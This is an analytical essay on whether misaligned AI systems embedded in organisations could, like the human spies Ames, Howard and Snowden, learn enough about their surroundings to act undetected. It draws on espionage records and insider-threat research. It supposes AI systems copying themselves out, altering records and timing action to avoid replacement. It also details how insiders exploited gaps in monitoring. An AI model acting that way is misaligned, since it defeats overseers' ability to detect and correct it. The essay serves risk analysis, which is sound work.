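# Human insiders as an analogy for AI systems embedded in organisations

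## The argument and its terms

The insider analogy compares AI systems that hold working roles in organisations with people who used their jobs to act against their employers. It is part of a debate about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Suppose such a system formed a plan that its owners would want to stop, such as copying itself to a computer outside their control or altering the records it keeps for them. It would need to know a lot about its surroundings, including who approves what, which logs anyone reads and whom a worried colleague would call. The question is whether it would know so little about institutions and people that its first plans would fail where humans can see them.

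If early attempts fail in plain view, people get a warning while the systems are still weak enough to stop. Writers on AI risk call this a "warning shot". According to Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures*, discussions of how likely an AI takeover is often turn to how humans would respond to warning signs. *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves open whether warning shots will come, and adds that nobody is ready to make full use of them. The insider analogy suggests one reason they might not come. If an AI system can learn its surroundings the way a new employee does, it may never make a clumsy first attempt.

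### The objection and the reply

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, published the part of the objection that concerns knowledge in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk). She starts from the idea that humans are powerful mostly because they share and accumulate discoveries, and much less because each of them is clever. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of this century, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is better off because of what he inherits from his society. An AI system as clever as one human would need its own access to that inheritance, and reading the internet would probably supply much of it. But people also copy habits and customs, learn directly from one another and acquire objects that incorporate other people's know-how.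 The owner of a factory, for example, profits from know-how that they may not be able to find written down anywhere.

Grace answers this point a few lines later, writing that such sources seem likely to be open to AI systems too, at least if people give them the same options as humans. Her best guess is that AI systems would be better than people at extracting what humanity knows. Organisations give an AI system some of the same options as humans when they give it a role with access to their files, messages or tools. A system in such a role is an embedded AI system.

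The reply from insiders puts historical cases underneath Grace's conjecture. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Legitimate jobs gave human insiders the knowledge of their organisations that they needed in order to act against them.
2. They gained that knowledge fast enough to matter.
3. An embedded AI system holds a similar role.
4. It can turn access into knowledge at least as well as a person can.

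If all four are true, a misaligned AI system could learn enough on the job to avoid an early, visible failure, so people should not rely on its ignorance to expose it.

Someone could accept any one of these premises and reject the next. The evidence for premise 1, that the job taught insiders what they needed, comes from people such as Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, and Edward Snowden, the contractor who copied files from the US National Security Agency. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies ideas from personnel security to AI, lists an understanding of the organisation and its security regime among the advantages insiders have over outsiders. That seems right in general, but a particular insider may have succeeded because the guards were lax, or because a foreign intelligence service told him what to look for. His success would then be weak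 evidence of what the job taught him.

"Fast enough" in premise 2 has to be measured against a deadline. The obvious one is the day somebody notices the insider, identifies it and stops it. An AI system has another deadline, because its owners may replace it with a newer model before it acts. Waiting to learn more therefore risks replacement, and a system that misjudged this risk might act on a poor understanding of the organisation.

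Premise 3, that the two roles are alike, is open to doubt for reasons that have little to do with how much an AI system knows. Grace points out that what a person can do depends on whether others employ them, listen to them and pay them, and that humans may choose not to extend much of this to AI. An employer who cannot verify an AI system's values would have a reason not to, since relying on the system would be a risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a future in which control stays mainly with people and organisations, and more and more of people's work consists of controlling AI. An AI system in that world might read everything an employee reads and decide almost nothing, which would be a serious obstacle for it even if it understood the institution perfectly.

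Plans can also fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. Grace raises the possibility that human behaviour stays hard to predict, and that uncertainty overwhelms any scheme much more complicated than the ones people already attempt. Even an insider who knows the organisation and its staff thoroughly would face that problem. So the four premises, if true, remove one cause of early failure but not the others.

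A single insider who learned enough in time disproves the claim that such learning is impossible. The same case is much weaker evidence against the more careful claim that most first attempts would go wrong, because that claim is about frequency. Famous cases are a poor guide to frequency, since official inquiries rarely examine people who gave up or whom a supervisor caught in their first week.

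### Who counts as an insider

In May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's technical authority for personnel security, broadened its definition of "insider". The term had meant a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. It now covers any person who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources, including people, processes, information, technology and buildings. NPSA uses a separate term, "insider threat", for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to.

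NPSA gave several reasons for changing its definition. Its research indicated that staff with no bad intent also cause harm, and a quick review of the literature found that most definitions are based on access and do not include malice. Partner bodies had recently made similar changes. Under the old wording, people also used one term interchangeably for everyone with access and for the few who abuse it. NPSA's introductory training material, *Insider risk mitigation digital learning*, describes an insider as someone whose access would enable them to do damage, whether or not they wish to.

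Not all writers have adopted the new definition. Martin and Mercer observe that it makes everyone an insider, and they keep the word for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They add that their definition covers AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". The wider definition still suits the comparison with AI better, because it does not depend on motive. An AI system that sorts a firm's invoices is an insider from the day it gets its login, whatever its aims turn out to be.

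The narrower group then needs its own name, usually "malicious insider". In *Insider Threat Study*, an analysis of fraud in American finance, Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) define a malicious insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who had authorised access to an organisation's network, system or data and deliberately exceeded or misused that access in a way that harmed the organisation's information or systems. NPSA's older research, a data collection published in 2009 and 2013, used the old definition, so anyone who reads "insiders" there in the new sense will mistake a sample of wrongdoers for a sample of staff.

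### Access, authority and knowledge

In its 2020 guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises states on guarding nuclear sites, distinguishes between the access, authority and knowledge that a job gives a person. Access covers the areas, equipment and information that people need for their work, including what they can reach remotely by computer. Authority is permission to carry out operations, and sometimes to direct other employees. Knowledge covers the facility, its activities and its systems, and ranges from slight to expert.

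In a school, for example, the night cleaner has keys to every room but can't give anyone orders. The head teacher can tell the office to pay a builder even while abroad and without any keys. The caretaker who retired last spring has handed in his keys and has no say in anything, but he knows that the kitchen alarm has never worked.

According to the IAEA, insiders have at least one of these attributes, and one may be enough to do harm. Its guide gives the example of a headquarters manager who has little access to the plant but could issue a counterfeit order to deliver material elsewhere. Insiders may also falsely claim authority or knowledge.

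Together the attributes allow an insider to pick the weakest target and the best moment, and to act gradually. The guide describes an insider who repeatedly removes nuclear material in amounts too small for the measuring system to register. The thief has to know roughly where the threshold lies, which requires knowledge of that facility's instruments and routines. This bears directly on visible failure, since a plan built around what the organisation does not measure may produce nothing for anyone to see.

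The distinction matters in practice for AI systems because owners decide what access and authority to grant and can list both as permissions, but they can't grant knowledge this way. Knowledge builds up from access, at a rate that depends on the learner. Premise 4 is a claim about how well an AI system turns access into knowledge.

### Knowledge of time and place

The knowledge insiders gain at work differs in kind from textbook knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of this difference in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), which distinguishes scientific knowledge, or knowledge of general rules, from knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. His examples of people who use the second kind are a shipper who makes his living from the half-empty voyages of tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows of passing opportunities, and a dealer who profits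 from differences in local prices. They rely on current local facts and need not know any general truth that others lack. Hayek also remarked how much people still have to learn in an occupation after their theoretical training, and how valuable it is to know the people and the local conditions.

He argued against central economic planning on the grounds that a planning office could never collect such knowledge, because it does not fit into statistics. The distinction works equally well within a single organisation, where situated knowledge is knowledge of how that organisation and its people work, including whom they trust, what they check and what they ignore. An example is knowing that the finance director signs anything put in front of her on a Friday afternoon, whereas knowing how double-entry bookkeeping works is general knowledge.

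A language model learns from an enormous quantity of text, so its general knowledge of bookkeeping, audits and office life is likely to be good before it starts any job. Grace's worry is strongest for situated knowledge, which the model lacks when it arrives. Some of this knowledge is in documents. For example, an AI system that can open the manual may learn at once that payments under £500 need no second signature. Other situated knowledge can be learned only from behaviour. A colleague finds out that the second signatory has stopped reading what he signs by standing at his desk, or by making a mistake that he fails to catch. Hayek's doubt about the planning office therefore applies here as a question about how much of what insiders used could have been learned from the files alone. If nearly all of it could, premise 4 looks easy to meet. If insiders relied on lunches and corridor talk,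 an AI system would need some other way to learn the same facts.

### How quickly?

At least three numbers in case records could answer the question "How quickly did the insider learn?", and they can differ by years.

A hypothetical clerk joins a company's post room on 3 March 2014. On 1 September 2021 she moves to the payments desk, where she can release money to suppliers. On 10 January 2022, after a row about her pay, she decides to steal, and on 7 February she pays her first false invoice. On that date her tenure, the time since she joined the organisation, is seven years and eleven months. Her time in post, the time since she entered the job that gave her the access she misused, is just over five months. Her time to act, from the decision to the first damaging act, is four weeks.

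A newspaper could truthfully describe her as a trusted employee of nearly eight years or as someone who stole from the firm within months of getting the chance. Researchers also choose which period to measure. Cummings and colleagues, for instance, measured tenure, the time from hiring to the start of the fraud.

None of these figures measures how long she took to learn what she used. Tenure sets an upper limit if she learned it inside the company, but she may have learned it much faster, because for most of those years she had no wish to steal. A long tenure is therefore weak evidence of slow learning. Time in post can underestimate the learning time. She had been at the payments desk for only five months, but she may have spent seven years in the post room noticing which departments lose their invoices and who never complains. She may have spent the four weeks after her decision finding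 her nerve or waiting for a supervisor's holiday. That last measure is also the hardest to obtain, since the date of a decision is usually known only from a confession or a diary.

The most informative case for the argument about AI would be a person who did serious damage soon after joining, before they had much time to learn anything from the inside. Someone who was new to a post but had a long career behind them would be much weaker evidence.

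### How to test an analogy

Reasoning from human insiders to AI systems is an argument from analogy, and such arguments have a standard form. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in some known respects. The source has a further feature, so the target probably has it too. Paul Bartha gives an example in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogical reasoning. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that the other planets may well have inhabitants because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and get their light from it, several turn on their axes, and some have moons.

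Each of those likenesses is real, but a longer list would not have helped Reid much. Life as we know it depends on water, a tolerable temperature and suitable chemistry, and he had no evidence about those. A test of an analogy therefore has to do more than count likenesses. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), sorted features into known likenesses, known differences and features not yet known to be either. She then looked at the source alone and asked what connects the likenesses with the feature in question, typically as cause and effect. The analogy has some force if that connection exists and the target lacks nothing essential to it. Bartha's similar criterion requires a clear connection in the source and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. An analogy that meets these conditions makes its conclusion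 plausible but does not prove it.

In the insider argument, the source is the employee, the target is the embedded AI system, and the further feature is enough situated knowledge to act against the organisation before anyone intervenes. Premises 1 and 2 state that the employee's job produced this knowledge, and did so in time. The relevant similarities are therefore in the activities that produced it, such as reading files, questioning colleagues and seeing which rules nobody enforces. An AI system draws no salary, which is a large difference from a clerk but doesn't affect whether it can find out which invoices go unread. The lack of a salary might well affect motive, which is a separate matter. A system may also keep no memory of yesterday's meeting, and this does affect what it can find out, because the clerk learned by combining observations from different days.

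A difference between the clerk and an AI system need not count against the conclusion. A system that can search ten years of e-mail in an afternoon might learn from reading what the clerk learned from gossip. Many points of comparison fall into Hesse's undecided class. For example, if a mail archive contains "approved, as usual" four hundred times, someone who works at the organisation may know that nobody opened the attachments. We would have to test whether an AI system would draw the same inference, and whether it would be right to.

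## Aldrich Ames and Edward Lee Howard at the CIA

Aldrich Ames was a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer who sold the identities of its Soviet sources to the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence and security service. He began in April 1985, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994. Edward Lee Howard was a CIA trainee. The agency dismissed him in 1983, before his first posting, and according to US officials he then gave the KGB details of American operations in Moscow. The two men betrayed some of the same operations at about the same time. Ames had served for 23 years and Howard for less than two and a half, so comparing them helps to distinguish what an insider learns over a long career from what he gets through access alone.

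### Ames's career in dates

The fullest public account of Ames is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), written by the committee's staff from closed hearings, interviews with Ames and a long internal report by the CIA's inspector general. Ames first worked at the agency as a schoolboy, marking classified documents for filing in the summers of 1957, 1958 and 1959. He returned full time as a clerk-typist in February 1962, aged 20, and spent five years working on records while taking a degree. In an unclassified abstract of the internal report, the inspector general dates this job from June 1962, when the agency finished processing him for staff employment. He read, coded, filed and retrieved papers about secret operations against an East European target.

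The CIA trained Ames as an operations officer, someone who recruits and manages sources, and sent him to Ankara in 1969. His superiors there concluded that he was unsuited to field work. From 1972 he worked mostly on the Soviet Union. He spent four years at headquarters, where he learned Russian, then five years in New York, where he handled two important Soviet sources, and two years in Mexico City. In September 1983 he became chief of the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations. Counterintelligence protects an intelligence service against its rivals, and Ames's branch reviewed whether the CIA's Soviet sources were genuine and whether anyone had exposed them. The post let him see every CIA operation worldwide that involved Soviet intelligence officers.

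Ames later said he first thought of espionage between December 1984 and February 1985, while worrying about debts and a divorce. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left a letter asking for $50,000. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources.

On the day of the letter, Ames had been at the CIA for about 23 years and in his post for 19 months, and his time to act was between two and four months. That last figure is uncertain because Ames believed the letter gave away nothing of value. The first damaging act may therefore be the handover 58 days later, which would make the interval between four and six months. He also told the committee's chairman that he had regarded the $50,000 as a single deal and thought he was finished when the KGB paid him on 17 May. If that is true, he decided to betray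 the sources after that payment and did so within 27 days of it.

### What Ames had to know

Ames addressed the letter to the man he knew to be the most senior KGB officer in the embassy. A member of the public could not easily have identified the embassy's KGB officers, but their identities were ordinary office knowledge in Ames's branch, which studied the KGB. He might have learned them at any time in his 13 years of work on Soviet matters.

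Ames then had to convince the KGB that he was a real CIA officer. The letter described two or three cases in which Soviets had offered their services to the CIA. Ames's colleagues thought the KGB controlled all of these volunteers, so the KGB would recognise the cases at once and, as he saw it, learn nothing. He added a page from his division's internal directory with his name highlighted, and an alias he had used with Soviet officials earlier in his career. Anyone in the division could presumably have supplied the directory page, but choosing the cases required knowing which volunteers the CIA distrusted. His branch assessed this, and its judgements were probably on file, so a newcomer who read those files carefully could have made the same choice.

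Ames's cover depended on work he had permission to do. Since early 1984 he had been helping a CIA field office in Washington look for possible sources among Soviet officials, using an assumed name, with the approval of his supervisor and the FBI. One of these officials, on returning home, suggested that Ames keep in touch with Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist at the embassy. When Ames asked for Chuvakhin at the reception desk on 16 April 1985, the CIA thought he was assessing a possible source, while Chuvakhin thought they were going to discuss security policy. The KGB then used Chuvakhin as its go-between, and the FBI later counted more than 14 meetings between the two men from May 1985 to July 1986.

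To keep these meetings going, Ames had to judge how his own side would see them. CIA officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he needed the contact to look promising enough to continue, but not so promising that people would study it closely or a colleague would want to take it over. By July 1985 he had stopped filing reports. He told the CIA Inspector General that full reports might have let officials spot contradictions, or led them to end the operation as useless, which would have removed his pretext. This is the best candidate in the case for knowledge that only experience could give, because Ames had spent years writing such reports and knew how superiors read them.

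Ames also benefited from gaps in oversight that he may not have fully understood. His direct supervisor had approved the meetings but had no authority over the operation. The field office had that authority but did not watch closely. More senior managers in his division said afterwards that they had not known of the meetings and would have forbidden them. The FBI asked two or three times where the reports were, but assumed that Ames was merely behind on his paperwork. This seemed plausible because he had always been slow with it, which had annoyed his managers for years.

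For the June handover, Ames needed to know who could expose him. The CIA's sources inside Soviet intelligence might learn that the KGB had a man in the agency and report it, and Ames admitted that this was partly why he betrayed them. Anyone in his trade would have seen the danger, and his job allowed him to read the papers that named the sources. He carried between five and seven pounds of message traffic out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the CIA no longer examined the packages its employees took home. An employee could have noticed the lack of checks within a few weeks of leaving the building each evening.

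Most of what Ames used in 1985 was therefore in files or visible to anyone who worked there. His long career may have mattered more for teaching him what the CIA tolerated. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train and apparently received only a spoken reprimand. The CIA did equally little about his drinking, his late accounts and his unreported relationship with a foreign diplomat, and it never officially reprimanded him in 31 years. He said that one of the things that had made espionage seem possible was his belief that the rules that governed others did not apply to him.

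Even so, Ames, an officer with 24 years' service, misjudged when the CIA would next give him a polygraph, or lie-detector, test. The agency was far behind schedule with its periodic tests of staff, and he had not taken one since 1976 and did not expect another soon. He had to take one on 2 May 1986, barely a year after his first approach, and later said that he might not have gone ahead had he known. The examiner noticed a reaction when he asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit Ames. Ames replied that people in his line of work naturally worried about that, and the examiner was lenient and passed him. FBI specialists who reviewed the charts in 1993 thought that the CIA had never resolved the signs of deception.

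### What the trainee knew

The CIA hired Howard in January 1981. According to Peters, in *The personnel problem*, the Directorate of Operations, the CIA's clandestine arm, chose him in 1982 for a first assignment in Moscow, its most sensitive post. To prepare him, the CIA told him about certain operations in the Soviet Union and gave him information that identified several of its sources there. Peters adds that Howard also learned the identities of CIA staff in Moscow. In 1983 Howard took a polygraph test and admitted to drug use and petty theft, and the agency dismissed him that June. Howard (1995), in *Safe House*, writes that this happened just before he was due to leave for the embassy.

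Accounts differ on when Howard first met the KGB. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence dates his decision to retaliate to late 1984. It puts his first meeting with the KGB in "January 1986" and a second "several months later in May 1985", so it evidently means January 1985 for the first. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the FBI stated in court papers that Howard met KGB officers in the Austrian resort of St. Anton on 20 September 1984. Vitaly Yurchenko, the KGB colonel whose defection exposed Howard, recalled seeing cables in 1984 that described a former CIA employee as a KGB source, which fits the FBI's date better. Whichever date is right, Howard had learned everything he could sell by June 1983, more than a year before the meeting.

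| | Ames | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the CIA full time | February 1962 | January 1981 |
| Gained the access he misused | From September 1983, as branch chief | Before June 1983, in training for Moscow |
| First approach to or meeting with the KGB | 16 April 1985 | 20 September 1984 or January 1985 |
| Time employed before that | About 23 years | 2 years and 5 months |
| Exposure or arrest | February 1994 | August to September 1985 |

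Edward Lee Howard never served in the field, but what he knew as a CIA trainee was enough to do grave harm. *The Spy Who Got Away*, a 1986 article, cites intelligence officials who said that Howard revealed how the CIA contacted its sources in the Soviet Union. They said this led directly to the arrest of Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet defence researcher whom the authorities later executed. CIA and FBI investigators made a more systematic estimate at a meeting in July 1988. They counted 16 recruited sources lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard could not have known about six of these, but he had certainly known about three and might have known about the other seven, so he could have betrayed at most ten.

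Ames could betray the sources Howard could not because his access was wider and more recent. Howard knew about operations in Moscow, while Ames could read about Soviet sources in any country. Howard's knowledge also stopped in June 1983, so he could not have given away cases that began after he left. Between September 1985 and January 1986, the CIA learned that three of its most important sources had been arrested, and Howard had known about none of them.

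Staying inside also let Ames keep supplying the KGB. When Yurchenko defected in August 1985, the CIA chose Ames as one of three officers to question him. Ames questioned him 20 times that summer and told the KGB everything Yurchenko revealed. He eventually admitted to compromising more than a hundred operations. The payments give a rough idea of how much more valuable Ames was to the KGB than Howard. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Defector's Rewards by Soviets Told* describes a book that suggested Howard may have received more than $160,000. By May 1989 the KGB had paid Ames over $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 for him.

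The extra damage, however, came more from Ames's post than from his years of service. Someone with Howard's two years at the agency could have copied the same papers in that post. Ames's long service mattered because it got him the post. A former colleague from New York, who remembered him as capable, asked for him by name, and the supervisors in Mexico City who knew about his drinking did not object. An employer who gives a newcomer wide access removes the need for long service, as the CIA did on a smaller scale with Howard.

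Howard is still an imperfect example of an insider who learned fast. He approached the KGB after the CIA dismissed him, so he had no colleagues to deceive and no cover to keep up. He only had to remember what the CIA had taught him for his next job. His case is good evidence that a newcomer can acquire very valuable secrets within two and a half years, but it is little help in judging how soon a newcomer could learn to operate undetected inside the organisation, which is harder.

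### What the CIA noticed

The losses caused by Ames were conspicuous. Officials in the Directorate of Operations had begun to sense a problem in May 1985, some weeks before he handed over his list, when Moscow suddenly recalled one of their sources. On 13 June, the day of the handover, the KGB stopped a planned meeting between a CIA officer and a source in the Soviet Union. Investigators later attributed that loss to Howard, although the source was also on Ames's list. The CIA then learned of the loss of three sources, all of whom the Soviets executed. It heard in September that the Soviets had arrested one in Moscow, in October that another had gone home on leave in August and never returned to his post in Europe, and in January 1986 that a third had been in custody since November.

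At first Howard seemed to explain the losses. Yurchenko's information identified him in August, and on 21 September, two days after the FBI confronted him, he evaded its surveillance and fled. By the end of 1985, though, the CIA's Soviet division knew that he could not account for all of them. One officer recalled that the KGB was "wrapping up our cases with reckless abandon". This puzzled the agency's specialists, who expected the KGB to protect a valuable source by acting slowly. Ames had no say in how the KGB used the names he gave it. His handlers told him that they regretted the arrests, but that the political leadership had felt it had little choice.

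The CIA Inspector General describes three explanations the agency considered. The sources or their CIA handlers might have made mistakes, so that each case failed for its own reasons. The KGB might have broken into the CIA's Moscow station or its communications. Or there might be a spy inside the CIA. Officials tested their communications late in 1985 and got no response from the KGB. In January 1986 they sharply cut the number of people who could see new Soviet cases, and some of those cases survived. The restriction was sensible, but it also reduced the pressure to find the cause, since several people later concluded that whatever had gone wrong was no longer happening.

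A senior official reviewed the lost cases for the CIA's director, William Casey, and found problems in each that could explain its loss. These explanations were hard to disprove individually, but he did not account for how many cases had failed at once. In January 1987 the division's counterintelligence chief wrote that he knew of no remaining Soviet case that was producing anything worthwhile.

### Why the arrest took until 1994

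In October 1986 the CIA set up a task force of four people to find out what had happened. They looked for patterns in the compromised cases but did not draw up a formal list of suspects or investigate likely individuals. The FBI, which had lost two important sources of its own, formed a team of six. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), this team found that as many as 250 people at the FBI's Washington office alone had probably known of the two cases. It did not check any of them for signs such as sudden wealth. The team reported in September 1987 without having explained the losses, and disbanded.

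Investigators spent the following years on several false leads. After a US Marine guard confessed to a relationship with the KGB, the task force spent months investigating whether he had let Soviet officers into the Moscow embassy, then dropped the theory in August 1987. The next month Ames, by then working in Rome, wrote to the KGB that the affair would draw attention away from him. The KGB was also planting stories that blamed the losses on careless work by the CIA. In 1988 the only investigator assigned to the compromises spent about a year examining a different employee, who had been living far beyond his salary on his spouse's inheritance.

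In November 1989 a colleague who knew Ames well told the CIA's new Counterintelligence Center that he was living beyond his means. The colleague also knew that Ames had known about the lost cases and that his wife's family was not rich. The investigator found that Ames had bought a house for $540,000, apparently without a mortgage, and by January 1990 the Treasury Department had reported three large cash transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month training course. No one took over his work, and when he returned his superiors gave him other leads. A thorough background investigation finished on 12 April 1991, the day Ames began his next polygraph test, so the examiners did not have its results. Ames passed four days later.

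The search picked up again in 1991, when two CIA officers and two people from the FBI began working on it together. They found that 198 CIA employees had had access to the compromised cases and picked out 29, including Ames, for close attention. In August 1992 a CIA member of the team compared the dates of Ames's meetings with Chuvakhin in 1985 and 1986 with Ames's bank records, and found that large cash deposits had usually followed on the next business day. Still, nobody asked the FBI to open an investigation until the team finished its report in March 1993. That September, FBI officers found a note in Ames's rubbish about a clandestine meeting. They arrested him on 21 February 1994, shortly before he was due to travel to Moscow on CIA business.

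Ames was less conspicuous at the time than he may now seem. Many of his colleagues drank heavily, and in October 1988 an investigator with ten suspects in a related search complained that there were so many "problem personalities" that nobody stood out. The employee with the inheritance had also looked guilty. But findings by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General weaken much of this defence. Only about forty CIA employees had across-the-board access to the cases lost in 1985 and 1986, and the records that linked Ames's meetings to his deposits already existed in 1987 and 1988, but investigators did not request them until the summer of 1992. The CIA Inspector General believed that neglect of the financial inquiry alone delayed the investigation by at least two years, and that the arrest came late "not because he was careful and crafty, but because the Agency effort was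 inadequate".

This judgement makes the case weaker support for the insider argument. Within months, Ames's first serious act caused a failure too large for anyone in the Soviet division to miss. The CIA still took seven years to identify him, and longer to stop him. His position caused some of the delay, because it gave him a ready explanation for meeting Soviets and let him send the KGB news of the search. Understaffing, a reluctance to suspect colleagues, and poor communication between offices caused much more. His nine years of freedom are therefore weak evidence that 23 years inside had taught him how to escape detection. He bought a Jaguar, told colleagues that his wife's family had money, and twice missed a meeting with the KGB because he had confused Vienna with Zurich.

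### How far the record can be trusted

The dates of Ames's jobs come from personnel files, and bank records and FBI observation support the dates of many of his meetings. The evidence for what he was thinking is largely his own account, which he gave after his arrest under a plea agreement that required him to cooperate. Parts of that account conflict. He told the committee's chairman that the first approach was a one-time deal, but he told FBI investigators that, in retrospect, he had left it open so that the Soviets would expect more. He described his debts to the chairman as "not a truly desperate situation", while the CIA Inspector General reports that he cited desperation over money as his main motive. He could not explain the crucial weeks between mid-May and mid-June 1985, and compared himself to a sleepwalker. The time he took to act is therefore measured from his recollection, nine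 years later, of when the idea first occurred to him.

The official accounts are also not fully independent of one another, since the Senate committee relied heavily on the CIA inspector general's report. All of them predate the 2001 arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI officer who had been selling secrets to Moscow in the same years, so their division of the losses between Ames and Howard may need correcting. Howard never stood trial, and investigators inferred what he told the KGB from what he had known and what went wrong afterwards. Where Ames had known the same secret, they could only presume which of the two had given it away first.

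## Edward Snowden and other leakers in technical or junior posts

Edward Snowden was a computer administrator who worked for contractors at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. From July 2012 he copied a very large number of classified files from its networks, and by June 2013 he had given them to journalists. Unlike Edward Lee Howard, who had already lost his job when he went to the KGB, Snowden was still at work. He had been in Hawaii for only about 15 weeks when he began copying. This is weaker evidence than it seems of the fast learning that the insider argument depends on, because he had done similar work before and could take the files without understanding most of them.

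### Snowden's career in dates

The fullest official account of the Snowden case is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee's staff compiled it over two years and released it with many passages blacked out. Snowden joined the CIA in August 2006 as a telecommunications technician, an entry-level support job, after less than a year as a contractor on one of its computer projects. The CIA posted him abroad in March 2007, and he was back in Washington by January 2009. That spring he moved to a company that ran computers for the NSA. Dell bought the company later that year.

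Snowden, still working for Dell, arrived at the NSA's site in Hawaii at the end of March 2012. He began mass downloading on 12 July. In December he tried to contact the journalist Glenn Greenwald, and in January 2013 he contacted the film-maker Laura Poitras. In late March he left Dell for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, where an analyst's job gave him access to more documents. On 15 May he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks off for medical reasons. Four days later he flew to Hong Kong, and Greenwald published the first article on 5 June.

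| Measured from | Time until the mass downloading began |
|---|---|
| Joining the CIA, August 2006 | Almost 6 years |
| Starting work on NSA contracts, May 2009 | A little over 3 years |
| Arriving in Hawaii, end of March 2012 | About 15 weeks |
| A reprimand at work, 22 June 2012 | 20 days |

The committee wrote that his duties in Hawaii resembled those of his previous three years with Dell, but its own chronology suggests that he had less experience than this implies. He spent a little more than a year at NSA sites abroad. Electrospaces' *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* (2019), a critical reading by a website about signals intelligence, says these were in Japan. After he returned to the United States in September 2010, the CIA refused to give him access to its information. Dell put him on leave for three months, then gave him a job between engineering and sales that needed no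 security clearance. He took another four months off before moving to Hawaii. By July 2012 he had worked inside the NSA for perhaps a year and a half in all, which is still quick but several times longer than 15 weeks.

His weeks at Booz Allen are even weaker evidence of fast learning. Electrospaces dates the start of that job to 30 March 2013, seven weeks before he left. He spent two of those weeks on a training course at NSA headquarters and only about a month at his new desk. But by then he had been in Hawaii for a year and copying files for more than eight months, so he already knew what he wanted from the new job.

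### What a systems administrator can reach

Aldrich Ames had wide access because the CIA wanted him to judge Soviet cases, which required reading and understanding them. A systems administrator installs updates, moves files between servers and manages accounts. This work may require access to a great many files, but he needs no opinion about what is in them.

In *Permanent record*, Snowden (2019) describes how the NSA's computers constantly searched ordinary drives for documents with labels that did not belong there, and alerted him when they found one so that he could decide how to remove it. One alert led him to a draft report on a secret surveillance programme, which someone in the inspector general's office had left on a system that he administered. He believed that only a few dozen people in the world had permission to read the report. He read all of it, and had not needed to know beforehand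 that it was there or whom to ask for it.

Elsewhere in the memoir Snowden writes that jobs like his came with "almost universal access to the employer's digital existence". He found it bizarre that the government gave so many of these jobs to outside contractors. Ames had worked at the CIA for more than twenty years before he got his widest access, while Snowden got his through an ordinary support job that mainly required a clearance and some technical experience.

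### What Snowden had to know

The committee found that none of the methods Snowden used to gather files required advanced computer skills. He used standard download tools that the NSA kept for its administrators, and simple programs of his own. Most of this was general knowledge that he could have brought from any large employer. He writes in his memoir that he could do the Hawaii job "in my sleep", so he probably didn't spend those 15 weeks struggling to learn it.

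Snowden did rely on some knowledge that an outsider could hardly have had. The committee reports that he knew what the NSA's monitoring recorded, and it found no evidence that the agency was aware of the weakness he used. The public record does not show whether he learned this in Hawaii or during his earlier work for the agency.

Snowden's knowledge of his colleagues seems to have been much poorer. Less than three months after joining the CIA, he took a complaint about staff morale to one of its ten most senior executives. His supervisor abroad recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. In Hawaii he had few friends at work, and colleagues remembered him as smart but arrogant. The committee says that he still persuaded several of them to give him their login details, and that one later lost his clearance and resigned. Snowden has denied tricking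 "an army of co-workers". If the committee is right, his colleagues may have agreed mostly because of his job, since people are used to requests from the person who fixes their computers.

Snowden knew least about the content of the documents. The committee puts the total at 1.5 million and thinks even he probably does not know everything in them. To read them all in the 311 days between the start of the mass downloading and his departure, he would have had to read more than 4,800 a day. The total excludes 374,000 blank documents that he downloaded from an Army message system, which he would not have taken if he had been choosing files by their content.

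The figure of 1.5 million is doubtful. The journalist Barton Gellman points out in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* that senior intelligence officials had repeatedly said they could only guess at the number. One assumed that Snowden took everything he could reach. But even a tenth of the official figure would be 150,000 documents, which would have been hard to read while also doing his job.

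Snowden's own account supports the view that the files were hard to understand. He describes finding programme names with no explanation, and explanations that did not make clear whether a programme existed or someone merely hoped to build it. He also looked for descriptions of how the NSA's collection tools worked, which he says existed only in engineering diagrams and raw schematics, never in presentations, however secret.

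In *Snowden Ten Years Later*, Schneier (2023) recalls reading the Snowden archive and finding code names for everything. The best-kept secrets were what the names referred to, such as which company had a given name or which software flaw the NSA was exploiting. These, he writes, "almost never appear in the documents". This partly answers the question that Hayek's distinction raised about how much an insider could learn from files alone. Snowden had access to an enormous number of files, but they left out some of the facts the agency most wanted to protect.

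### Bulk collection and selective use

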